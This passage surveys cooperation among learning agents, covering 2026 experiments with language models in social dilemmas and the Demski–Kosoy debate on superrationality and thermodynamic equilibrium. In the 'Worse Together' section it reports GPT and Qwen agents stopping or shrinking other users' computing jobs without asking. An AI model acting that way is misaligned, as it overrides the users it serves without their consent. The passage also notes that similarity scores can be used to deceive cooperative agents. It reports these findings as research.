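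In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had six language models play four social dilemmas, including the running game, with instructions to maximise their own points. In a single round, every recent model nearly always defected, whether or not it reasoned step by step first. They then added arrangements that make cooperation possible in equilibrium. In the table, 0 is the average payoff if everyone defects and 1 is the payoff if everyone cooperates. The last column shows the result after simulated selection, in which models that earn more become more common.

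| Arrangement | All models equally common | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| Single round | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Repeated play with the same partner | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| New partner each round, recent record visible | 0.32 | Not measured |
| A mediator that can act for the players | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Binding contracts with payments | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Repetition helped a great deal, and selection, which imitates users switching to models that earn more, removed most of the remaining losses. The models did not learn during selection. Permanent defection by everyone is still an equilibrium under all of these arrangements, so the improvement depends on the strategies the models start with.

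The models' cooperation in repeated play hardly changed when the chance of another round varied between 0.7 and 0.9. These values all exceed the 1/2 threshold for grim trigger in the running game, so this is compatible with sensible play. Other evidence suggests that many models do not adjust to the stakes. In *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026), six players each start with 40 units and contribute to a common pool over ten rounds. If the pool falls short of 120, everyone loses whatever they have left with probability p. An equal share of the target is 20, so for a group that cares only about its average payoff, contributing is worthwhile only if p is above 1/2. When the instructions said that only an agent's own payoff mattered, GPT-5.6 Luna was the only model to go from contributing little at low risk to contributing its equal share at high risk.

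According to the same paper, tests with copies of one model can hide this, because an agent that responds to the situation may make the same moves as one that follows a fixed rule. *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (2026) finds that reasoning models tend to give more weight to a partner's strategy than non-reasoning models do.

Many language models also reason about similarity as embedded agents do. Kundu and colleagues told nine models how similar their decision-making was to their partner's, then had them play one round of the running game. Six models always defected at 0% similarity and always cooperated at 100%, reaching full cooperation somewhere between 60% and 80%. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every level. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most at 80% and not at all at 100%. In their written reasoning, the models mostly justified cooperation as the best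 choice for themselves.

But the models were poor at judging whether a similarity score was meaningful. When the score supposedly came from comparing random dice rolls or coin tosses, only two of the five models recognised it as noise, and even those two sometimes cooperated when it was 100%. Models also tended to rate each other as very similar after reading each other's reasoning. An agent that cooperates because of such a score is easy to deceive. In a related 2026 study by Meulemans and others, language-model agents were given no score and instead inferred similarity from past interactions.

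Actual similarity also seems to help. In *Representational Similarity and Model Behavior in Multi-Agent Interaction*, 276 pairs of language models played eight games, and pairs with more similar internal representations cooperated more but produced less novel work.

Practical tasks pose problems that the prisoner's dilemma leaves out. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) compared one agent serving several users of a shared resource with a team in which each user had their own agent. In one of the four settings, 4 to 16 researchers shared a computing budget too small for all their jobs. The table shows how much of the best possible total value each arrangement achieved.

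| Arrangement | Claude Opus 5 | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| One agent for everyone | 64% | 32% |
| One agent per user, able to send messages | 30% | 12% |
| One agent per user, no messages | 7% | 2% |

A lower total does not prove that another outcome would have been better for every user. But some of the loss was waste, because teams used part of the budget on jobs they never finished. Many agents also did nothing, and the share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66% to 10% as teams grew from four to sixteen. GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank other users' jobs between four and seven times per episode without asking, while Opus 5 agents never did.

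Conflicting interests explain only part of this. In a second setting, agents booked urgent patients into a full clinic calendar, and Opus 5 teams succeeded more often without direct messages (81%) than with them (70%). Clearer instructions to book urgent patients the same day, and to act on information from any caller, raised the success rate of teams with messages to 95%, compared with 84% for a single agent.

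In a third setting, agents placed group orders, and one user had a special request. The agent that placed the order had almost always been sent the request, but in a third to a half of cases it ordered before reading the request. In reruns of failed episodes, Opus 5 teams honoured the request 46% of the time with no changes and 73% of the time when the software blocked the order until the agent had read its messages.

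## Whether rational learners should be expected to reach Pareto-optimal outcomes

If two capable learners end in mutual defection, it is unclear whether either has made a mistake. Abram Demski and Vanessa Kosoy argued about this in 2019 in the comments on Finnveden's post. They agreed that a theory of rational choice has to explain how an agent learns about its situation, but disagreed about what the theory should guarantee when learners interact.

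Kosoy had named problems involving superrationality as one class that was still puzzling. According to the GreaterWrong wiki page *Superrationality*, Douglas Hofstadter invented the term for the kind of rationality that leads players to cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma. A superrational player reasons as if it controlled the other player's policy too. Hofstadter chose a new word to avoid arguing over the definition of "rational", which is roughly what Demski and Kosoy later argued about.

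### What Demski asks for

Demski's position has three parts. The first is a concession that nobody can demand Pareto-optimal outcomes with arbitrary partners, such as permanent defectors.

The second is that one can demand Pareto-optimal outcomes from agents that use the same algorithm. The third is that the algorithm should also be hard to exploit. Demski points out that some strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma already have both properties. Two tit-for-tat players each get 2 points in every round. Against a permanent defector, tit-for-tat loses 1 point in the first round and nothing afterwards, and it never falls more than 3 points behind any partner.

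However, tit-for-tat is a fixed strategy for one game, and a learner has to handle games it has never seen. Demski's candidate was the generalised Pavlov rule, which Demski admitted converges slowly and is fairly easy to exploit. Tit-for-tat therefore proves that the two properties are compatible in the prisoner's dilemma, but it is still an open question whether a general learning rule can have both at an acceptable speed.

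### What Kosoy expects instead

Kosoy thought it more reasonable to expect good agents to converge to a Nash equilibrium, or to some stricter version of one. The two Bayesian agents who each gave a 5% probability to having a responsive partner correctly predict that they will see only defection, and neither expects to gain by changing strategy. If we judge each agent separately by what it could have done given its beliefs, we find nothing to criticise. Both could do better if they changed strategy together, but neither can make that change alone.

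Kosoy also thought that theorists should first explain how learners reach even a Nash equilibrium, given the grain-of-truth problem, and worry about superrationality later.

But Kosoy allowed for a compromise. Some equilibria of a repeated game are Pareto-optimal, and learners might be overwhelmingly likely to reach one of them because it has the largest basin of attraction (the set of starting points from which learning leads there). Suppose two players in the running game consider only tit-for-tat and permanent defection. At γ = 0.9, tit-for-tat needs no more confidence in the partner than the 11% that grim trigger needs, so most starting beliefs favour cooperation. With more strategies, the basins are much harder to work out.

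Demski replied that requiring the agents to share an algorithm still seemed fair. Kosoy answered "Maybe?" and asked what counts as the same algorithm, what an agent gives up in other situations to have the property, and whether rationality requires it.

### What counts as the same algorithm

The Q-learners of Bertrand and colleagues escape mutual defection because both players act from one shared table. If each player has its own table, a difference in a single starting value can make them switch to cooperation at different times, even when they have the same code and payoffs. Suppose that in the same game (T = 3.8, R = 3.6, P = 2, S = 1.8, γ = 0.6 and α = 0.1) both players start by valuing defection after mutual defection at 7, but Row values cooperation there at 6 and Column values it at 5.5. Two players sharing either table could reach cooperation. With separate tables, Row is ready to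 cooperate after 17 rounds of mutual defection and Column only after 34, so Row cooperates alone and gets 1.8 instead of the 3.6 it would have got if Column had switched at the same time.

Kosoy returned to the question in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023), a survey of open problems in the theory of learning agents. Its easiest case is a symmetric game between exact copies that either never randomise or share their random numbers. Each copy sees that the other always matches its move, so even a simple learner finds out that cooperating brings 2 and defecting brings 1.

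If the players have different roles, exact copies can still coordinate, but they need some way to weigh one role against the other. Suppose an agent in the running game must choose a plan before it knows whether it will be Row or Column, and assigns probability w to being Row. Cooperating in both roles is worth 2. Defecting as Row and cooperating as Column is worth 3w, which is more than 2 if w is above 2/3. In that case the copies agree on a plan that leaves Column with 0, which is less than its minimax payoff. The outcome is Pareto-optimal for any w. Kosoy suggests thinking of the prior over roles as a notion of fairness.

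Agents from different designers will at best be inexact copies of each other. Kosoy hopes to prove that agents with similar priors adopt similar policies, and that they play nearly Pareto-optimally if they know how similar they are. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* treats only one case as settled. If a game has a single Pareto-optimal outcome and every payoff table the agents might have ranks the outcomes in the same order, agents that reason in this way always play Pareto-optimally, however different they are. The prisoner's dilemma does not meet these conditions because it has three Pareto-optimal outcomes.

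### What the property costs with other partners

A learner that tries to coordinate with copies of itself has to spend time trying before it knows whether its partner is a copy. With ε = 0.0001, two players using the content and discontent rule need about 13,000 rounds to find cooperation in the running game. Suppose a learner moves at random for that long, then defects permanently if it hasn't found cooperation. Against a permanent defector, it averages 0.5 per round while it searches. At γ = 0.9999, the search takes up 73% of the total payoff weight, so the learner averages 0.64 per round instead of the 1 it would get by always defecting. At γ = 0.999999, the search takes up 1.3% of the weight and the learner averages 0.99.

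The loss from the search therefore disappears as γ goes to 1, the limit Kosoy prefers, provided the search has a fixed length. For an agent with ordinary patience, it can exceed any gain the agent could make.

Tit-for-tat also misses a chance to earn more against an unconditional cooperator, getting 2 per round when it could get 3 by defecting. But testing for such partners requires defecting, which risks ending cooperation permanently if the partner plays grim trigger, the same risk the Thompson sampler took.

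### Whether rationality requires it

Kosoy's last question is the hardest to settle with an example, because Kosoy and Demski would describe the same pair of permanent defectors differently. Kosoy would say they are in equilibrium, while Demski would say they are using a bad algorithm, since one that was better for both of them was available.

A side argument in the same thread illustrates the difference. Suppose Row plays the running game against a predictor that always expects Row to repeat its last move, and that cooperates when it expects Row to cooperate. The predictor then behaves like tit-for-tat, and Row does better by defecting if γ = 0.3. Kosoy considers defection the right choice, since an agent this impatient prefers a gain now to a larger gain later.

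Demski thinks Row can still have something to regret. If the predictor studies Row's program before the first round, a program that is sure to cooperate gets 2 from the first round on, while a program that is sure to defect gets 1, so impatience is no reason to defect. Kosoy objected that Row would have to learn somehow that the predictor is reliable. If Row learned it by meeting many such predictors, it would also learn that cooperating makes them cooperate, and ordinary learning theory would cover the case. Demski suggested that Row might learn it before the first round by practising on smaller versions of the problem.

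By 2023 Kosoy had still not taken a position. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* lists three possibilities: a theory of superrational learners may build on a theory of how learners reach classical game-theoretic equilibria, the two theories may be largely independent, or classical equilibria may be the wrong target.

### Thermodynamic equilibrium

Later in the 2019 thread, Kosoy reported "an interesting thought that made me update towards your position", which was a way to get cooperation without adding it to the definition of rationality. Kosoy had worked out the main idea with a colleague four years earlier and described it in *Superrationality in arbitrary games* (2015).

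In a thermodynamic equilibrium, players usually choose good strategies but sometimes choose worse ones, and the worse a strategy is, the less often they choose it. Let U(a) be the expected payoff of strategy a, given how the others play. A player with temperature τ chooses a with probability

exp(U(a)/τ) / Σ exp(U(b)/τ),

where the sum runs over all the player's strategies b. The players are in equilibrium when this holds for all of them at once. An equivalent definition is that each player maximises its expected payoff plus τ times the entropy of its choice, a measure of how unpredictable the choice is. At high temperatures players choose almost at random, and at low temperatures they nearly always choose a best response. Every finite game has at least one such equilibrium at every temperature above zero.

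Economists call this a logit equilibrium. *Homogeneity Bias* traces it to work by McKelvey and Palfrey in 1995 and interprets its players as boundedly rational, making a mistake less often the more it would reduce their payoff. Kosoy considers the limit where these mistakes vanish. A zero-temperature equilibrium is a profile that thermodynamic equilibria approach along some sequence of temperatures going to zero.

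In one round of the running game, defection yields exactly 1 more than cooperation whatever the other player does. Each player therefore cooperates with probability 1/(1 + exp(1/τ)), which is about 12% at τ = 0.5 and 0.005% at τ = 0.1, and approaches zero as the temperature τ does. Thermodynamic equilibrium does not help the players cooperate here, because nothing a player does can affect how the other responds.

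### Why mutual defection becomes unstable

The analysis changes when players choose between strategies that react to each other. Suspicious tit-for-tat defects in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move. The table shows what a very patient player earns per round in the running game by using each row's strategy against each column's.

| | Always defect | Suspicious tit-for-tat | Tit-for-tat |
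|---|---|---|---|
| **Always defect** | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **Suspicious tit-for-tat** | 1 | 1 | 1.5 |
| **Tit-for-tat** | 1 | 1.5 | 2 |

Suppose both players start out as permanent defectors. Against a permanent defector, suspicious tit-for-tat earns the same payoff as permanent defection, because it defects first and then copies the opponent's defections. Nash equilibrium allows any choice between tied strategies, so both players can stick with permanent defection. The exponential formula gives strategies with equal payoffs equal probabilities, so at a low temperature each player is about as likely to play suspicious tit-for-tat as to defect permanently.

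Tit-for-tat is now the better choice. It averages 1.25 against an even mixture of those two strategies, while each of them gets 1 against the same mixture. At a low temperature almost all the probability moves to tit-for-tat, and when both players use it, they cooperate. The players don't need to be extremely patient for tit-for-tat to do best. At γ = 0.9 it still averages 1.16 against the mixture, and it beats the other two whenever γ is above 0.73.

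In reply to a comment on the 2015 post, Kosoy argues that mutual defection is generally unstable because some strategies do as well as defection against a defector and better against other opponents. Biologists use a similar test when they ask whether a population of defectors can resist newcomers who do as well against defectors and better among themselves.

Unlike the exponential formula, the older idea of trembling-hand equilibrium lets the theorist choose which mistakes players make. It requires each strategy to remain a best response when the other player occasionally makes those mistakes. Suppose a defector's rare mistakes mostly lead it to play a contrarian strategy, which does the opposite of its partner's last move. Permanent defection then looks better than tit-for-tat, because it gets 3 a round from a contrarian while tit-for-tat gets only 1.5. The exponential formula excludes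 this choice of mistakes. A contrarian earns 0 against a permanent defector, and a mistake that lowers its payoff by 1 in every round is far rarer than a switch to suspicious tit-for-tat, which doesn't lower it at all.

### The metathreat hierarchy

Kosoy began in 2015 with programs that read each other before a single round, rather than with a repeated game, but this approach failed. For example, a program might cooperate with probability p if it recognises the other program as its own kind, and defect otherwise. In the running game, two such programs get 1 + p each, and a player who submits anything else gets at most 1. With p = 0.3, both are stuck at 1.3, although p = 1 would give them 2. Kosoy believes that this equilibrium survives at zero temperature for every p above 0.

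Kosoy interprets such a program as an infinite tower of threats. The first threat is to defect against anyone who doesn't cooperate with probability p, the second is to defect against anyone who doesn't make the first threat, and so on. If the tower had a top, no player would have a reason to make the highest threat, and then none would have a reason to make the one below it, down to the first.

Each game in the metathreat hierarchy has a finite level, starting with the original game at level 0. At level 1, a strategy is a rule for responding to the other player's move, using m coin flips. At level 2, it is a rule for responding to the other player's level-1 rule, and so on for higher levels. The rules respond to each other repeatedly, and the payoffs come from the long-run frequencies of the moves. Kosoy requires every rule to have at least one response that remains possible whatever the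 other player does, which guarantees that the frequencies don't depend on where the process starts. A metathreat equilibrium of level k is the distribution of moves in the original game that results from a zero-temperature equilibrium at level k, as m goes to infinity.

With m = 7, the smallest probability a rule can give to any response is 1/128. A forgiving rule always cooperates after cooperation and cooperates with probability 1/128 after defection. Two players who use this rule end up cooperating all the time. Against a permanent defector, it gets 0.99, almost as much as defection does. A wary rule always defects after defection and cooperates with probability 127/128 after cooperation. It gets exactly 1 against a permanent defector and about 1.5 against the forgiving rule. The forgiving and wary rules correspond to tit-for-tat and suspicious tit-for-tat in the table. If players choose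 only among these two rules and permanent defection, mutual cooperation is again the only zero-temperature equilibrium.

Kosoy believes that the forgiving rule also wins when all level-1 rules are available and m is large, so that mutual cooperation is the only level-1 metathreat equilibrium of the prisoner's dilemma. The post gives no proof, and the belief seems to be wrong for some dilemmas. The definition counts each way of assigning responses to the coin flips as a separate rule, so nearly all the rules that always defect after defection cooperate about half the time after cooperation. These rules all do equally well against each other, so they are equally likely at zero temperature. In the donation game, with benefit b and cost c, one more cooperative move against such a partner costs c and brings back about b/2. If b is less than 2c, this is a net loss, and mutual defection survives.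 The running game, with b = 2 and c = 1, is on the boundary.

Kosoy's other open questions about the hierarchy include whether the set of equilibria stops changing at high levels and whether the equilibria are Pareto-optimal from some level upwards.

### The claim for strategies that react to the last move

Kosoy changed position in 2019 after realising that the same principle works in repeated games, where players respond to moves they have seen and don't need to read each other's programs. Kosoy was "rather confident" that the following theorem would hold once it was formulated more rigorously: if strategies in the repeated prisoner's dilemma depend only on the opponent's previous move, then mutual cooperation is the only thermodynamic equilibrium as γ goes to 1.

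There are eight such strategies, because a player can choose either opening move, either response to cooperation and either response to defection. In the running game, one can go through them by hand. If both players are very patient and mix strategies in the same way, mutual cooperation is the only outcome that remains as the temperature goes to zero. Equilibria in which the two players mix differently need a separate argument.

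*The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* describes a pair of tit-for-tat players as an approximate equilibrium, but in this outcome each player chooses tit-for-tat about two thirds of the time and unconditional cooperation about one third. The two strategies do equally well against tit-for-tat, so without exploiters the formula would give them equal probabilities. That many unconditional cooperators would attract exploiters. The most dangerous is the contrarian, which gets 3 a round from unconditional cooperators and 1.5 from tit-for-tat, and so averages more than the 2 from mutual cooperation if tit-for-tat's share is below two thirds. A slight increase in contrarians favours tit-for-tat, which gets 1.5 against them while an unconditional cooperator gets 0. This keeps tit-for-tat's share near two thirds. Contrarians become vanishingly rare, and the players cooperate in nearly every round.

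### How the result depends on the payoffs

The researcher Stuart Armstrong asked in a comment on the 2015 post whether cooperation would survive in every dilemma where the players rank the four outcomes in the usual order. Kosoy answered that it would not, because the size of the payoffs also matters. If R is less than the average of T and S, both players want to lower the probability of cooperation.

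Suppose two players with the forgiving rule are cooperating and one begins to defect occasionally. Each defection gains that player T − R, but it then loses R − S when the partner responds in kind. In the running game the gain is 1 and the loss is 2, so defecting leaves the player worse off. In the variant with T = 5, the gain is 3 and the loss is still 2, so defecting leaves it better off. *The iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Akin, 2013) explains that the condition 2R > T + S makes mutual cooperation the only outcome with the largest total payoff. When the condition fails, steady cooperation is the wrong target because taking turns defecting is better for both players.

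The players may fail to reach that better target, though. In the variant with T = 5, tit-for-tat against suspicious tit-for-tat leads to turn-taking, which gives each player 2.5. Two tit-for-tat players get 2 each, and two suspicious ones get 1 each. If both players choose among the eight reactive strategies in the same way, there is a zero-temperature equilibrium in which each plays tit-for-tat with probability 3/4 and suspicious tit-for-tat with probability 1/4. Each then averages 2.125, which isn't Pareto-optimal, because players using such simple strategies can't reliably coordinate on who defects first.

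### The conjecture for finite-state strategies

Kosoy's wider conjecture, which allows more complicated strategies, is that in any suitable repeated game with finite-state strategies, all thermodynamic equilibria are Pareto-optimal as γ goes to 1. A finite-state strategy has a limited number of internal states. Each state prescribes a move, and the strategy changes state in response to what the other player does. Kosoy found this more natural than limiting how many rounds a player remembers, since an agent has no reason to forget everything before a certain date. Allowing every possible strategy would probably fail, as allowing every program did in 2015.

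"Suitable" excludes games with irreversible moves. If the first round fixed everyone's payoffs permanently, the game would amount to a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, whose only zero-temperature equilibrium is mutual defection. Kosoy was less sure about also excluding irreversible strategies such as grim trigger.

The 2023 version is more specific about how the temperature should behave and about having enough states. It adds up payoffs over the whole game rather than per round, and the temperature on this total must be large compared with 1 and small compared with 1/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.9999, for example, it might be 100. Against a permanent defector, tit-for-tat then loses 1 in total, all in the opening round. This lowers its odds by only 1%, so it hardly discourages a player from trying tit-for-tat. Against tit-for-tat, a permanent defector's losses accumulate over the rounds to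 nearly 10,000, which lowers its odds by a factor of about e^100.

If the temperature on the total were 0.01, the opening loss of 1 would also lower the odds by a factor of e^100, and this argument would fail. In that case, among the eight reactive strategies, suspicious tit-for-tat can start the escape from mutual defection, because it loses nothing against a defector. For larger sets of strategies, the order in which γ and the temperature approach their limits could matter a great deal, and the conjecture does not specify whether the number of states should be uniformly bounded.

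Even a proof of the conjecture would provide only part of what Demski asked for, because the conjecture describes equilibria and learners would still have to reach one. There are about 10^24 possible machines with ten states that read one of two moves each round, far too many for a learner to try one by one. Kosoy hopes that if all the equilibria are efficient, suitable learners will reach an efficient one using methods that don't explicitly aim for efficiency. Superrational behaviour would then follow from classical game theory, at least in some situations, and there would be less reason to argue about whether to require it.

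### Comparison with proper equilibrium

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, asked in a comment on the 2015 post whether the new concept differs meaningfully from proper equilibrium, which Kosoy named in 2019 as a possible standard for good agents. Proper equilibrium also assumes that players make rare mistakes, and it requires worse mistakes to be much rarer than milder ones, however small the difference in payoff. Kosoy thought it plausible that the two concepts coincide at zero temperature. At positive temperatures, the thermodynamic version gives more exact predictions, and it extends naturally to games with infinitely many strategies.

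They can disagree at zero temperature. Suppose Row gets 1 from either A or B if Column plays Left, but if Column plays Right, A still gives 1 and B gives 0. Column always gets 1 from Left and 0 from Right. At τ = 0.1, Column plays Right about once in 22,000 rounds, so A is only slightly better, and Row chooses it with probability 50.01%. As the temperature falls, Column's mistakes become rare faster than Row becomes sensitive to them, and Row's probability of choosing A approaches one half. In a proper equilibrium, Row always plays A, because B is worse if Column ever makes a mistake.

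The example also contradicts the 2015 post's claim that every zero-temperature equilibrium is a trembling-hand equilibrium, since trembling-hand equilibrium rules out B too. The difference may not matter much for the argument about mutual defection, because with only the three strategies in the table, a proper equilibrium also has to be cooperative. Suspicious tit-for-tat is slightly better than permanent defection if the partner might play tit-for-tat by mistake, so a player must play it far more often than permanent defection, and then tit-for-tat is better still.

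### Work on the conjecture since 2019

Nobody appears to have published a proof or a counterexample. ALTER, a research organisation, offered a $50,000 prize for the best substantial contribution to Kosoy's research programme by October 2023, and eligible topics included the conjectures about superrationality and thermodynamic equilibria. Kosoy has since added notes to *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* about progress on several other problems, but none about this one. For repeated games, Kosoy has turned to haggling, but writes in a review of *Infra-Bayesian haggling* that the jury is "still very much out" on that idea too.

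The closest proved result is older and uses a different kind of noise. *Finite Automata in Undiscounted Repeated Games with Private Monitoring* (Romero, 2011) studies infinitely patient players who sometimes misperceive each other's moves. Limiting them to finite-state machines reduces the number of possible equilibrium outcomes. When the machines have two states, win-stay, lose-shift is essentially the only equilibrium strategy that leads to cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, because it gets both players back to cooperating after a false signal. This supports Kosoy's hunch that restricting players to simple machines narrows the possible outcomes. But Romero's players break ties as they please, so permanent defection, which Kosoy introduced temperature to remove, is still an equilibrium.
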